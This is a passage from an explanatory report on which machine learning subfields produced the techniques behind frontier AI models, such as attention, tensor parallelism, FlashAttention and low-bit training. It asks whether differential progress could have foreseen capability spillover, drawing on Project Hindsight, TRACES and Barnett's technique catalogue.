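# Which machine learning subfields fed frontier AI capabilities, and whether researchers could have predicted it

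## The question and the reasoning it tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Its developers build it from techniques that many research communities developed, often with different aims, such as translating sentences, recognising speech, running simulations on supercomputers, teaching programs to play games and describing how particles diffuse. Some techniques came from researchers who wanted to make AI safer.

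Historians and experimenters can study where the techniques came from and how much each one contributed. The question also matters in practice because many people who worry about severe harm from AI want to speed up protective research relative to research that creates danger. This strategy, called differential progress, assumes that someone can tell the two kinds of research apart before the results are known. The record of past techniques is one of the few ways to check whether anyone could have done so.

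### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose outcome depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and give the network the beginning of a passage. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

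Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a single token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty in the right token gives zero. Researchers usually measure pretraining by the average loss on text the model has not seen in training. A lower loss tends to go with better performance on most tasks, though nobody can tell from the loss whether the model can, say, debug a program.

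Lowering the loss takes a great deal of arithmetic. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual kind of network, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to make the prediction and four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who wants a better model can use more compute or find a technique that gets a lower loss from the same compute. Some techniques matter mainly because they make it possible to use more compute, for instance by spreading one training run over thousands of chips.

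A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is later training that shapes the model's behaviour and skills to fix this. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and code.

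Developers can also use more computation when somebody runs the finished model. They can let it write out its reasoning at length before it answers, have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or give it tools such as a web browser and a command line. A technique can be applied at any of these points, and a research community that contributed a lot to one may have contributed nothing to the others.

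### Which capabilities count as dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm. The standard examples are finding exploitable flaws in software, helping someone make a biological weapon, and automating AI research, which is included because it could speed up the development of the other abilities.

None of these dangerous capabilities needs its own technique. A model finds software exploits by reading code, keeping track of a long line of reasoning and trying things out, and a programmer repairing the flaw needs the same skills. So the history of dangerous capabilities is mostly the history of general capability. Post-training is a partial exception because developers choose the tasks, and practice on programming problems is much closer to writing exploits than practice on polite conversation is.

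The overlap creates a problem for anyone doing protective work, because a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, including to people who intend harm. A gain in general capability that comes from research with another purpose is called capability spillover, or a capabilities externality.

### Differential progress and its three premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first stated the strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002). He was writing about hazards that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and he counted machine intelligence among the technologies that might cause them. He conceded that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, preventing it is probably impossible. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore argued that they should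 try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that would mean developing vaccines, sensors and diagnostics before new biological weapons arrive.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. By their definition, a risk-reducing technology can make a risky technology safer, defend against its harm without changing the technology itself, or replace it with something that does the same job, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuels. They said the principle depends on people being able to anticipate which technologies will matter and to change their timing, and they thought both were sometimes possible.

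Both statements concern technologies, such as a vaccine or a power source. People in AI safety often apply the argument at a much earlier stage, to a research agenda or even a single paper, when it is far less clear what will result. Applied this way, the argument rests on three premises.

The first premise is that research directions differ in their effect on danger. If every advance helped attackers and defenders equally, changing the order of advances would achieve nothing. The premise seems sound in extreme cases, such as a catalogue of software exploits compared with a method for detecting them. It seems weaker for most machine learning research, which falls between those extremes and where a better training method helps with everything.

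The reasoning also requires that people can predict the difference when they choose what to work on, fund or publish. The prediction need not be perfect, but how accurate it must be depends on what is at stake on either side. A later section treats this formally.

The reasoning also assumes that one group's choice changes what happens. That change is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the work not been done. Suppose a laboratory shelves a new training method and a competitor publishes the same method eight months later. The laboratory's decision delayed the method's publication by eight months. The delay could matter a lot if other people used the time to finish a protective measure, and very little otherwise.

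The two halves of the strategy depend on these premises to different degrees. Funding plainly protective work takes less foresight than identifying, among a thousand harmless-looking papers, the one whose method every frontier model will later use. Someone could doubt that anyone can make that prediction and still think protective work is worth funding, as long as it doesn't advance capabilities too much.

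### Why origins are hard to assign

The history of techniques can test the first two premises if the techniques' origins are clear. But every technique has immediate and distant precursors, so its origin depends on how far back one chooses to look, and several communities may have a fair claim to the same idea. Even a clear origin would not test the third premise, because the group that published first may have been only slightly ahead of another.

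American officials ran into all of these difficulties in the 1960s, when two government bodies tried to determine what research had been good for and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

The final report on the earlier effort is the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969). Defense Department teams studied 20 recent weapon systems and pieces of military equipment, among them the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft, a howitzer and two naval mines. Where they could, they compared each with the older system that had done roughly the same job, and listed the science and technology that was new. They asked an engineer for the source of each advance, then interviewed that source and asked the same question, until they reached the person who had the original idea. They counted each novel idea, together with the work that first tested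 it, as an "event". With about three months for each system, they documented 710 events, which they estimated was between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search might have found.

Of those events, 91 percent were technology and 9 percent science. By motive, 61 percent came from work on a particular weapon system or system concept, and another 27 percent from work on general-purpose military technology such as rocket propellants. Nearly all of the science also came from attempts to solve a given problem. Undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge with no application in view, accounted for 0.2 percent of all events. Sherwin and Isenson (1967), two of the project's leaders, put it at 0.3 percent in an earlier summary, *Project Hindsight*, and either figure amounts to one or two of the 710 events.

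The teams generally looked back only to about 1945 for technology and 1935 for science. Fewer than 16 percent of the technological events led back to science done after 1935; the others drew directly on nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that undirected science might well prove useful over fifty years or more. They thought it mostly reached engineers in compressed form, as settled theory, or through handbooks, textbooks and university courses, and a count of recent events would miss all of that.

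How events were labelled also mattered. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering classed all eight events from the history of the transistor as directed research because they took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which it considered obviously oriented towards applications. Yet the Office acknowledged in the same report that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. The credit could go to telephone engineering or to quantum physics, depending on whether one records where the work was done or what knowledge it required.

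The National Science Foundation, which exists in large part to fund undirected research, sponsored the second study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, which traps reactive molecules in an inert solid so that chemists can study them. For each one, the study charted the key research events and sorted them into nonmission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. Some of the charts go back to the 1850s. The chart for magnetic ferrites, which served as memory in early computers, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. In between, it covers telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and it has the most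 events in the 1930s.

About 70 percent of the events in TRACES were nonmission research, while undirected research made up a fraction of one percent in Hindsight. The difference in time span probably accounts for much of the gap. Nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, which is roughly as far back as the Hindsight teams traced weapons of the late 1950s and early 1960s. But the studies also traced different things and used different definitions, and TRACES covered only five inventions. Each study also gave most of the credit to the kind of research its sponsor paid for.

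Tracing a technique's history further back doesn't automatically tell us more. The history of any electronic device eventually leads back to Maxwell's equations. That far back, most techniques share the same origins, so tracing them doesn't help someone decide what to fund or avoid this year.

Counting events also has a weakness, because it gives them all equal weight. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended this with the example of a missile's guidance computer, in which transistors would have been of little use alongside bulky, leaky capacitors and lead storage batteries. That seems to be better evidence that the contributions cannot be separated than that they are equal. AI researchers have less of this problem, since they can run an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one component of a model to see how much it contributed.

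A count of this kind also cannot show what would have happened otherwise. The Defense Department directly funded 85 percent of the Hindsight events while paying for an estimated 55 to 65 percent of the country's research in science and technology. The report concludes that the department could not have relied on others to produce the knowledge. That may be true, but the teams studied only weapons, where one would expect the military to have funded the research, and they did not investigate whether anyone else was close to the same results.

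The Hindsight report contains more evidence about prediction than its headline figures suggest. The teams worked backwards because pilot studies had found that researchers, especially in basic work, seldom knew of many of the uses their results would eventually have. Engineers much closer to the product also misjudged what was already known. In at least three programmes, the department began development after assurances that the necessary knowledge was in hand, but the dates of the events show that it was not. For one of these, the Lance missile, about 41 percent of the events came after development had started. The teams also looked closely at a sample of important scientific contributions. Fairly often, colleagues had known of the approach and disagreed sharply about its merit, and the researcher had left to find money elsewhere. The project studied only successes, so its data cannot show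 how often doubting colleagues were right about other ideas.

There is no single correct place to stop when tracing the origins of an AI technique, so this report uses a fixed rule. A technique's source subfield is the research community that first worked it out, judged by the problem those researchers were trying to solve. "Worked out" means that they had it running in a form a present-day developer would recognise, a requirement that avoids tracing every technique back to nineteenth-century mathematics. Earlier ideas count as ancestors, and two communities that worked out the same technique independently share the credit.

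Classifying techniques by the problem they were developed to solve departs from Hindsight's treatment of the transistor, which it classified by employer. Companies employ so many AI researchers that classifying by employer would label most recent techniques industrial research, leaving little to compare. If a company's translation group devised a method to improve translation, the source is machine translation, whatever the company later used the method for. Judging counterfactual effect takes separate evidence, such as a rival group publishing much the same idea a few months later.

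## What published frontier models are built from

Companies rarely explain how they build their most capable models. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tend to publish more, and their technical reports cite the papers whose methods they used. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) followed those citations and catalogued 36 pretraining techniques behind two such models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compiled the list to study whether limits on computing power would slow research, but it also helps trace where the techniques came from.

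### Barnett's 36 techniques

Both models were among the best open models when they were released. Because both inherited much from earlier versions, Barnett examined five models in total, three generations of Llama and two of DeepSeek. A technique qualified only if the developers had used it or had cited it as the inspiration for something they used.

In Barnett's categories, nine of the techniques spread training over many chips and seven make each step of the calculation more efficient. Eight change the network's architecture, six change the training process, four concern data or tokenization, and two are scaling laws, which help developers decide how to allocate their compute. So 16 of the 36 mainly concern how to carry out the computation.

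Barnett also labels 29 techniques as industrial and seven as academic. Sorting them by source subfield rather than by employer gives a different picture:

| Source subfield | Techniques | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 15 | mixture-of-experts layers, predicting several tokens at once |
| Computer systems for neural networks | 15 | tensor parallelism, FlashAttention, 8-bit arithmetic |
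| Machine translation | 3 | the transformer, byte-pair encoding |
| General neural network training | 2 | AdamW, RMSNorm |
| Scientific computing | 1 | warp specialization |

A few of these placements are debatable. Translation researchers invented RMSNorm, a way to keep the numbers inside a network in a steady range with little computation, but they wanted it to work in any network. Barnett also lists two language-modelling techniques twice, once for the original paper and once for DeepSeek's version.

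Still, 30 of the 36 came from people who were already trying to improve language models or run neural networks more efficiently. Somebody in 2020 could easily have named both communities as likely sources for the next frontier models. Picking out the papers would have been far harder, but the catalogue can't show how much harder because it contains only techniques that ended up in a finished model. Hindsight had the same gap. A count also understates the importance of machine translation, because its three techniques are the older ones, from 2015 to 2018, and both models are built on the transformer, which was developed for translation.

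Citations are an imperfect guide to origins in other ways. Five of the 17 techniques Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, and Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. Developers may also stop citing techniques that everyone uses. Barnett lists RMSNorm and SwiGLU (a component of the network's layers) only under Llama, though DeepSeek's models use both. Residual connections, which came from image recognition and let information skip past a layer, are not on any of Barnett's lists.

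For each technique, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments. The transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about 150,000 times as much. At the high end, the experiments on predicting several tokens at once used almost 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Excluding papers whose experiments needed almost no compute, the typical amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Yet researchers could have developed about half of the techniques with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

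These figures omit failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate what the research cost. Even so, a laboratory or regulator that reviewed only expensive experiments would not have reviewed the transformer.

### Splitting one model across many chips

Thirteen of the techniques give the same answer as the calculation they replace, apart from rounding. Engineers can test most of them with a few passes through a large model, without fully training it. This is why nine papers on Barnett's list needed almost no compute, although they did need a lot of hardware.

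Tensor parallelism is a good example of how such techniques work. In *Megatron-LM* (2019), Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues at the chip designer NVIDIA wanted to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters. At four bytes each, the parameters take 33 gigabytes, more than the 32 gigabytes of memory on each of their GPUs. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments, needs additional memory for every parameter. Data parallelism, the simplest way to share the work, gives each chip a full copy of the model and a different portion of the text, so it fails when the model doesn't fit in one chip's memory.

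Shoeybi and colleagues cut up the matrices inside each layer instead. In one part of a layer, the network multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix B. Two chips can share this as follows:

1. Each chip takes all of X and half the columns of A. One computes f(XA₁) and the other f(XA₂).
2. Each chip multiplies its result by the matching half of the rows of B, which gives f(XA₁)B₁ on one chip and f(XA₂)B₂ on the other.
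3. The chips exchange these partial results and add them up, so that both hold the full answer.

Dividing A by columns avoids an extra exchange between the chips. If they divided A by rows, each chip would hold only part of every sum, and the chips would have to add the parts before applying f, because applying f to each part first can give a different result. For example, if f replaces negative numbers with zero, f(3 − 2) is 1, but f(3) + f(−2) is 3. Attention, the other part of the layer, already runs as several independent calculations called heads, so each chip can take some of them. A whole layer needs two exchanges when the model makes its predictions and two more when the program works out the adjustments.

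Shoeybi and colleagues ran 64 copies of a model on 512 GPUs, with each copy split over eight GPUs and processing different text. This setup reached 76 percent of the speed that perfect scaling from one GPU would have given.

Much of this came from high-performance computing, the field that builds and programs supercomputers. The exchange in the last step is an "all-reduce", a standard operation in the Message Passing Interface, which scientific programmers adopted in the 1990s. They were splitting matrix products among processors even before then. Shoeybi and colleagues also drew on Mesh-TensorFlow, a 2018 system that could divide a network in similar ways but required a special compiler. They found a way to divide the network that suited the transformer and needed only a few extra lines of ordinary code.

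Other groups were working on the same bottleneck. In 2018 alone, three groups published versions of pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers of a model on successive chips, like stations on an assembly line. So the loss of any one paper would probably have delayed large models by months rather than years, though this can't be tested.

Some of the later work, including ZeRO, appeared at the main supercomputing conference. ZeRO divides the optimizer's extra numbers among chips. Its purpose was still to train large neural networks, so high-performance computing counts as its ancestor. Only warp specialization came directly from scientific computing. It gives groups of threads on a GPU different jobs, so some fetch data while others calculate. Bauer, Treichler and Aiken devised it in 2014 to simulate combustion chemistry, and DeepSeek later used it to train a language model.

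### FlashAttention

A GPU can often process numbers faster than it can fetch them from memory. The A100, a common NVIDIA chip of the early 2020s, has at least 40 gigabytes of main memory, which delivers up to 2 terabytes a second. The about 20 megabytes of memory next to its processing units is roughly ten times faster.

Attention makes heavy use of the slow memory. For each token, the network calculates a score for every token it can look back at. The softmax function turns the scores x₁, x₂, … into weights that sum to one by dividing each e^xᵢ by the sum of all the exponentials. The output is the weighted average of those tokens' values. With N tokens there are about N² scores. A standard program writes all the scores to slow memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, then writes the weights out and reads them back to calculate the output.

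*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by processing the tokens in blocks small enough for the fast memory. Softmax divides by a total over all the scores, which is not available until the last block, so the program keeps a provisional total and corrects it with each block.

Suppose one token has scores of 1, 2, 3 and 1 for four others, whose values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The program handles two at a time. To keep the exponentials from growing too large, it first subtracts the highest score so far from each score. For the first two tokens the highest score is 2, so the exponentials are e⁻¹ = 0.37 and e⁰ = 1. They add up to 1.37, and the weighted sum of the values is 0.37 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 23.7. The program keeps both sums and the highest score, and discards the individual scores.

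In the next block, the highest score is 3. The terms are 1 and e⁻² = 0.14, which add up to 1.14, and the weighted sum is 35.4. Because the maximum has risen from 2 to 3, the program multiplies the earlier sums by e⁻¹, turning 1.37 into 0.50 and 23.7 into 8.7. The totals are then 1.64 and 44.1. Dividing 44.1 by 1.64 gives 26.9, exactly the result of applying softmax to all four scores at once.

Training uses the attention weights again to work out how to adjust the model. FlashAttention recalculates them, which takes more arithmetic but moves less data to and from memory. In a test on a medium-sized version of GPT-2, it did 13 percent more arithmetic than standard attention, but moved 4.4 gigabytes instead of 40.3 and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. In full training runs, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 three times as fast as a popular public implementation, but beat the training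 speed record for BERT, an earlier language model, by only 15 percent.

Dao and colleagues described both of FlashAttention's main techniques, working in blocks and recalculating, as well established, and pointed to similar methods in numerical linear algebra, image processing and databases. The running correction also had a precedent in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018), which finds the maximum and the total in one pass, using a method inspired by an old way of calculating a variance as the data arrive. Less than six months before FlashAttention, Rabe and Staats had published an exact form of attention that did not need to store all N² scores. Dao and colleagues' contribution was to see that memory traffic was the bottleneck and to write a program that reduced it. Many researchers at the time were trying to reduce the arithmetic with approximations, but these often made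 attention no faster in practice.

### Using fewer bits

Developers also save memory and time by storing each number in fewer bits. This changes the results of the computation, so researchers have to train models to measure how much accuracy is lost. One paper on 8-bit training in Barnett's catalogue used about 10²³ FLOP, whereas the ZeRO paper used almost none.

Shoeybi and colleagues did much of their arithmetic in 16 bits in 2019. DeepSeek-V3 used 8 bits for much of its training, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model pretrained in a 4-bit format on 25 trillion tokens. The only positive values in a typical 4-bit format are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so each small block of numbers shares a scale that multiplies these values. With a scale of 2⁻⁸, a parameter of 0.013 is rounded to 3 × 2⁻⁸, or about 0.0117.

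Rounding like this would erase most of the tiny adjustments that training makes, so quantization-aware training keeps a precise copy of every parameter, uses a rounded version for each calculation and applies the adjustments to the precise copy. DeepSeek now uses the method in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and credits it to a 2018 paper by Jacob and colleagues, who wanted image recognition to run on phones.

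Much of this work helps only on particular chips. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, notes that the 8-bit speedups in a later version of FlashAttention are unavailable on the A100 and older chips. The gains are also limited. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, points out that no chip can be more than fully used and no number can take less than one bit. Shoeybi and colleagues' program reached 30 percent of one GPU's theoretical peak, so perfect code could have made it at most 3.3 times faster.

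The essay adds that engineers do much of this work just to keep chips as busy in larger clusters as in smaller ones, so it should not count as algorithmic progress on top of the growth in compute. That seems like the right way to avoid counting the same gains twice. But developers could not have used the larger clusters effectively without this work, so it should get part of the credit for scale in an account of which research fed frontier capabilities.

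### What the models of 2026 added

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers pretraining, post-training and the supporting software in unusual detail. Many of the model's components are already on Barnett's list. The model keeps the transformer, the prediction of several tokens at once, and DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts layers, which divide a layer into hundreds of small networks and use only a few for each token.

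The biggest changes are to attention, and they reduce the computation and memory needed for very long inputs. Some layers merge every four tokens into one compressed entry, and a scoring step that takes little compute selects the 1,024 most relevant entries for each new token. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and use all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of input, a new token attends to about 1,000 entries in the first kind of layer and 8,000 in the second, plus the 128 most recent tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that, at that length, the model needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 percent as much memory for earlier tokens. This helps models that reason at length or work through long tasks with tools.

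An ordinary optimizer treats each parameter separately. The new optimizer, Muon, adjusts each matrix as a whole and evens out the adjustments, so that a few dominant directions do not outweigh the rest. It uses Newton–Schulz iteration, a method from numerical linear algebra that needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well. Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in December 2024 in a post on Jordan's website, which later papers such as *EnergyCal* (2026) cite directly. Muon had done well in informal contests to train small networks quickly. Seven months after the post, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it had trained its flagship model with Muon, after adding a fix for instability. Someone watching only conferences and large laboratories could easily have missed Muon.

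DeepSeek also widened the residual connections into several parallel streams, an idea from other researchers, but found that training became unstable with many layers. Its solution bounds the mixing between streams with a matrix-rescaling procedure that Sinkhorn and Knopp published in 1967.

In post-training, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and then combined them into one student model through on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. Distillation replaced a stage that had mixed different kinds of reinforcement learning.

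The supporting software draws on fields even further from machine learning. A theorem prover checks the arithmetic that locates data in memory. A write-ahead log, a technique from databases, saves each token as the model produces it so that an interrupted run can resume. The model practises programming tasks in virtual machines, a technology from cloud computing, with hundreds of thousands of isolated environments running at once. People working on databases or virtual machines had little reason to think about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see how they could have forecast their effect on it.

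DeepSeek did not foresee everything in its own model either. Sudden jumps in the loss disrupted training, and its engineers found two remedies by experiment. They published both but said they did not fully understand why the remedies worked.

Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, that handles long inputs differently. Most of its layers use linear attention, which updates a fixed-size memory with each token instead of looking back at all earlier tokens. Zhang and colleagues at Moonshot developed this version of linear attention in *Kimi Linear* (2025) by giving an earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, finer control over what it discards from memory. Linear attention revives an idea from recurrent networks, which the transformer had largely displaced.

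Companies now quickly reuse parts of each other's model designs. The mixture-of-experts design in Moonshot's Kimi K3 is essentially one NVIDIA had used in its Nemotron models, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka. K3's remaining attention layers used a method from DeepSeek, which Moonshot replaced in November 2026 with a newer DeepSeek method. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines Moonshot's linear attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention and widened residual connections, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. This copying is good evidence that competitors found the published parts useful, but it doesn't show how long they would have needed to develop equivalents themselves.

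A parts list also doesn't show how much each part matters. Moonshot estimates that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its compute as K2 did, but that figure covers the new architecture, the data and the training recipe together. Raschka reports that a new part that lets a layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers brought small but consistent improvements and added about 4 percent to the cost of training. Working out how much each of the other changes contributed would take ablations.

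The best closed models may contain parts that are not on any of these lists. When DeepSeek released V4, it judged the model's reasoning to be three to six months behind the frontier, and Moonshot ranked K3 below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. More compute, better data or unpublished techniques might account for the difference.

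## Attention and the transformer: machine translation and its borrowings

Llama 3, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 are transformers, networks whose central operation is attention. Researchers developed attention to stop translation software from losing information in long sentences.

### From one vector to many

The neural translation programs of 2014 had two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Both were usually recurrent networks, which read or write one word at a time and update a fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), called the hidden state, after each word. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used a separate LSTM for each half. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and discards. The encoder turned the whole source sentence into a single vector, and the decoder wrote the translation from that vector, which had the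 same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck. They gave a single-vector program a long English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The French translation started well but ended with a phrase meaning "based on his state of health".

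They kept one vector for every source word instead. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder scores all the source words for relevance and takes a weighted average of their vectors. The scoring formula, now known as additive attention, is a small neural network:

score(s, h) = vᵀ tanh(Ws + Uh)

Here h is the vector for one source word and s is the decoder's current hidden state. Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector v. Softmax, the function in the FlashAttention example, turns the scores into weights. The program learns the weights along with everything else from pairs of translated sentences, so nobody has to specify which French word corresponds to which English word.

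Bahdanau and colleagues measured the results in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match a human translator's. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the English-to-French score from 17.8 to 26.8. A network with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, still higher than the 17.8 for the network without attention. With longer training, the best network reached 28.5, while Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase, scored 33.3. Much of that gap came from rare words. The networks' vocabularies held only the 30,000 most common words in each language, and on sentences without unknown words the best network narrowly beat Moses.

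Attention had a precursor in handwriting synthesis. In 2013 Alex Graves built a network that produced pen strokes for a given text and used a similar weighted window to track which letter it was writing. The window could move only forwards, which suits handwriting but not translation, where word order can change, as when "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne". Bahdanau and colleagues credited Graves's work and removed this restriction. They also noted that their method had to compute a score for every pairing of a source word with a translated word. This was not a problem for sentences of 15 to 40 words, but they thought it might limit the method's use on other tasks.

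### Simpler scoring, with an example

In 2015 Luong, Pham and Manning, who worked on translation at Stanford, tried several simpler ways to score. One was the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the Google paper that introduced the transformer, adopted the dot product with one change:

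Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the network multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices to get three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The rows of Q, K and V hold these vectors for all the tokens. The network compares a token's query with the keys to determine which tokens match, then averages the values, giving more weight to those of better matches. The number d is the length of a key.

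Suppose a token has the query (1, 2, 0, 1) and can attend to three tokens. Each key has four numbers, so the program divides each dot product by √4 = 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Scaled score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (10, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 10) |
| C | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (10, 10) |

The output is 0.245 × (10, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (10, 10), or about (3.35, 7.55). Most of it comes from token B, whose key matches the query best.

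Without the division, token B's weight would be 0.87. The division matters more when the keys are longer. If the numbers in two vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with 64 numbers it is typically around 8 in size. Since e⁸ is almost 3,000, one token would often take nearly all the weight. Small changes to the other scores would then hardly affect the output, giving the training program little information about how to improve the model. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why additive attention had done better than unscaled dot products when the keys were long.

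"Attention Is All You Need" used the dot product because it was faster in practice, not because it measured relevance better. In theory, dot-product and additive attention need similar amounts of computation, but the dot products for every pair of tokens can be computed in a single matrix multiplication, for which engineers had already written very fast code. The paper suggests that a more sophisticated way to compare tokens might help.

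### What the transformer removed and kept

Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent networks. A recurrent network cannot process the tenth word until it has processed the ninth, which leaves much of a GPU idle during training. In a transformer, every token attends directly to the others in the same sentence, and these computations can run for all tokens at once. The decoder masks later tokens so that each prediction uses only the earlier ones. Since the training data already contains the correct earlier words, the decoder can predict every word of a training sentence in a single pass.

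"Attention Is All You Need" kept the separate encoder and decoder, and the decoder still attended to the source sentence much as in 2014. Between the attention steps, an ordinary two-layer network processed each token separately. The paper also split attention into eight heads, each with its own smaller queries, keys and values, so that the model could relate each token to others in several ways at once. A version with a single head scored 0.9 BLEU lower than the one with eight.

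Without recurrence, the transformer had no information about word order, so it added a different pattern of sine and cosine waves to the token vector at each position. The waves were one of several workable choices, since a version that learned its own position vectors scored almost the same, 25.7 BLEU against 25.8.

The main tests were translation from English into German, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for training, and into French, with 36 million. On German, the larger transformer scored 28.4, and the smaller one scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training on eight GPUs. The best earlier result, 26.4, came from several convolutional networks working together, which took about 23 times as much computation to train as the smaller transformer. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring words in successive layers, so they can also process a sentence in parallel. Later experiments compared transformers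 directly with LSTMs.

Vaswani and colleagues also tried the transformer on parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure. With little tuning and only 40,000 training sentences, it came close to the best specialised system, which suggested that the design might be useful beyond translation. They proposed trying attention on images, audio and video, but did not propose training a transformer on general text and then adapting it to other tasks, which is how the design came to matter for frontier models.

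"Attention Is All You Need" did anticipate that long inputs would require much more computation. The work in an attention layer grows with n²d and in a recurrent layer with nd², where n is the number of tokens and d is here the length of each token's vector. With vectors of 512 numbers, attention needs roughly a thirteenth as much work as recurrence for a 40-token sentence, but about 2,000 times as much for a million tokens. The paper proposed, as future work, letting each token attend only to its neighbours, and developers are still working on the same problem in DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.

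The field probably did not depend on this one paper. At least three earlier designs had used convolutions to avoid processing text one word at a time, and one of them came out only a month before. Researchers had already used attention within a single text for summarisation and reading comprehension. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrence with attention for the transformer, had co-written a 2016 paper that used no recurrence for a smaller task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Somebody would probably have combined these ideas before long, though perhaps not in a form that ran so well on GPUs.

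### Parts from other fields

Some of the transformer's other parts solved problems unrelated to translation. Residual connections, for example, made very deep networks trainable. To adjust an early layer, the training program passes an error signal back through the later ones, and the signal can shrink at every step. If each layer multiplied it by 0.8, only about one part in 70,000 would remain after 50 layers. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in recurrent networks in a 1991 thesis, and the LSTM eased it by carrying part of its memory forward unchanged.

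Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber brought the idea to ordinary deep networks in May 2015. In their Highway Networks, as *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explains, a layer computes H(x)·T(x) + x·C(x), where H(x) is its usual output and the learned gates T and C control how much to transform and how much to carry through. Seven months later, He and colleagues at Microsoft dropped the gates, so that a layer simply adds its output to its input:

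output = x + F(x)

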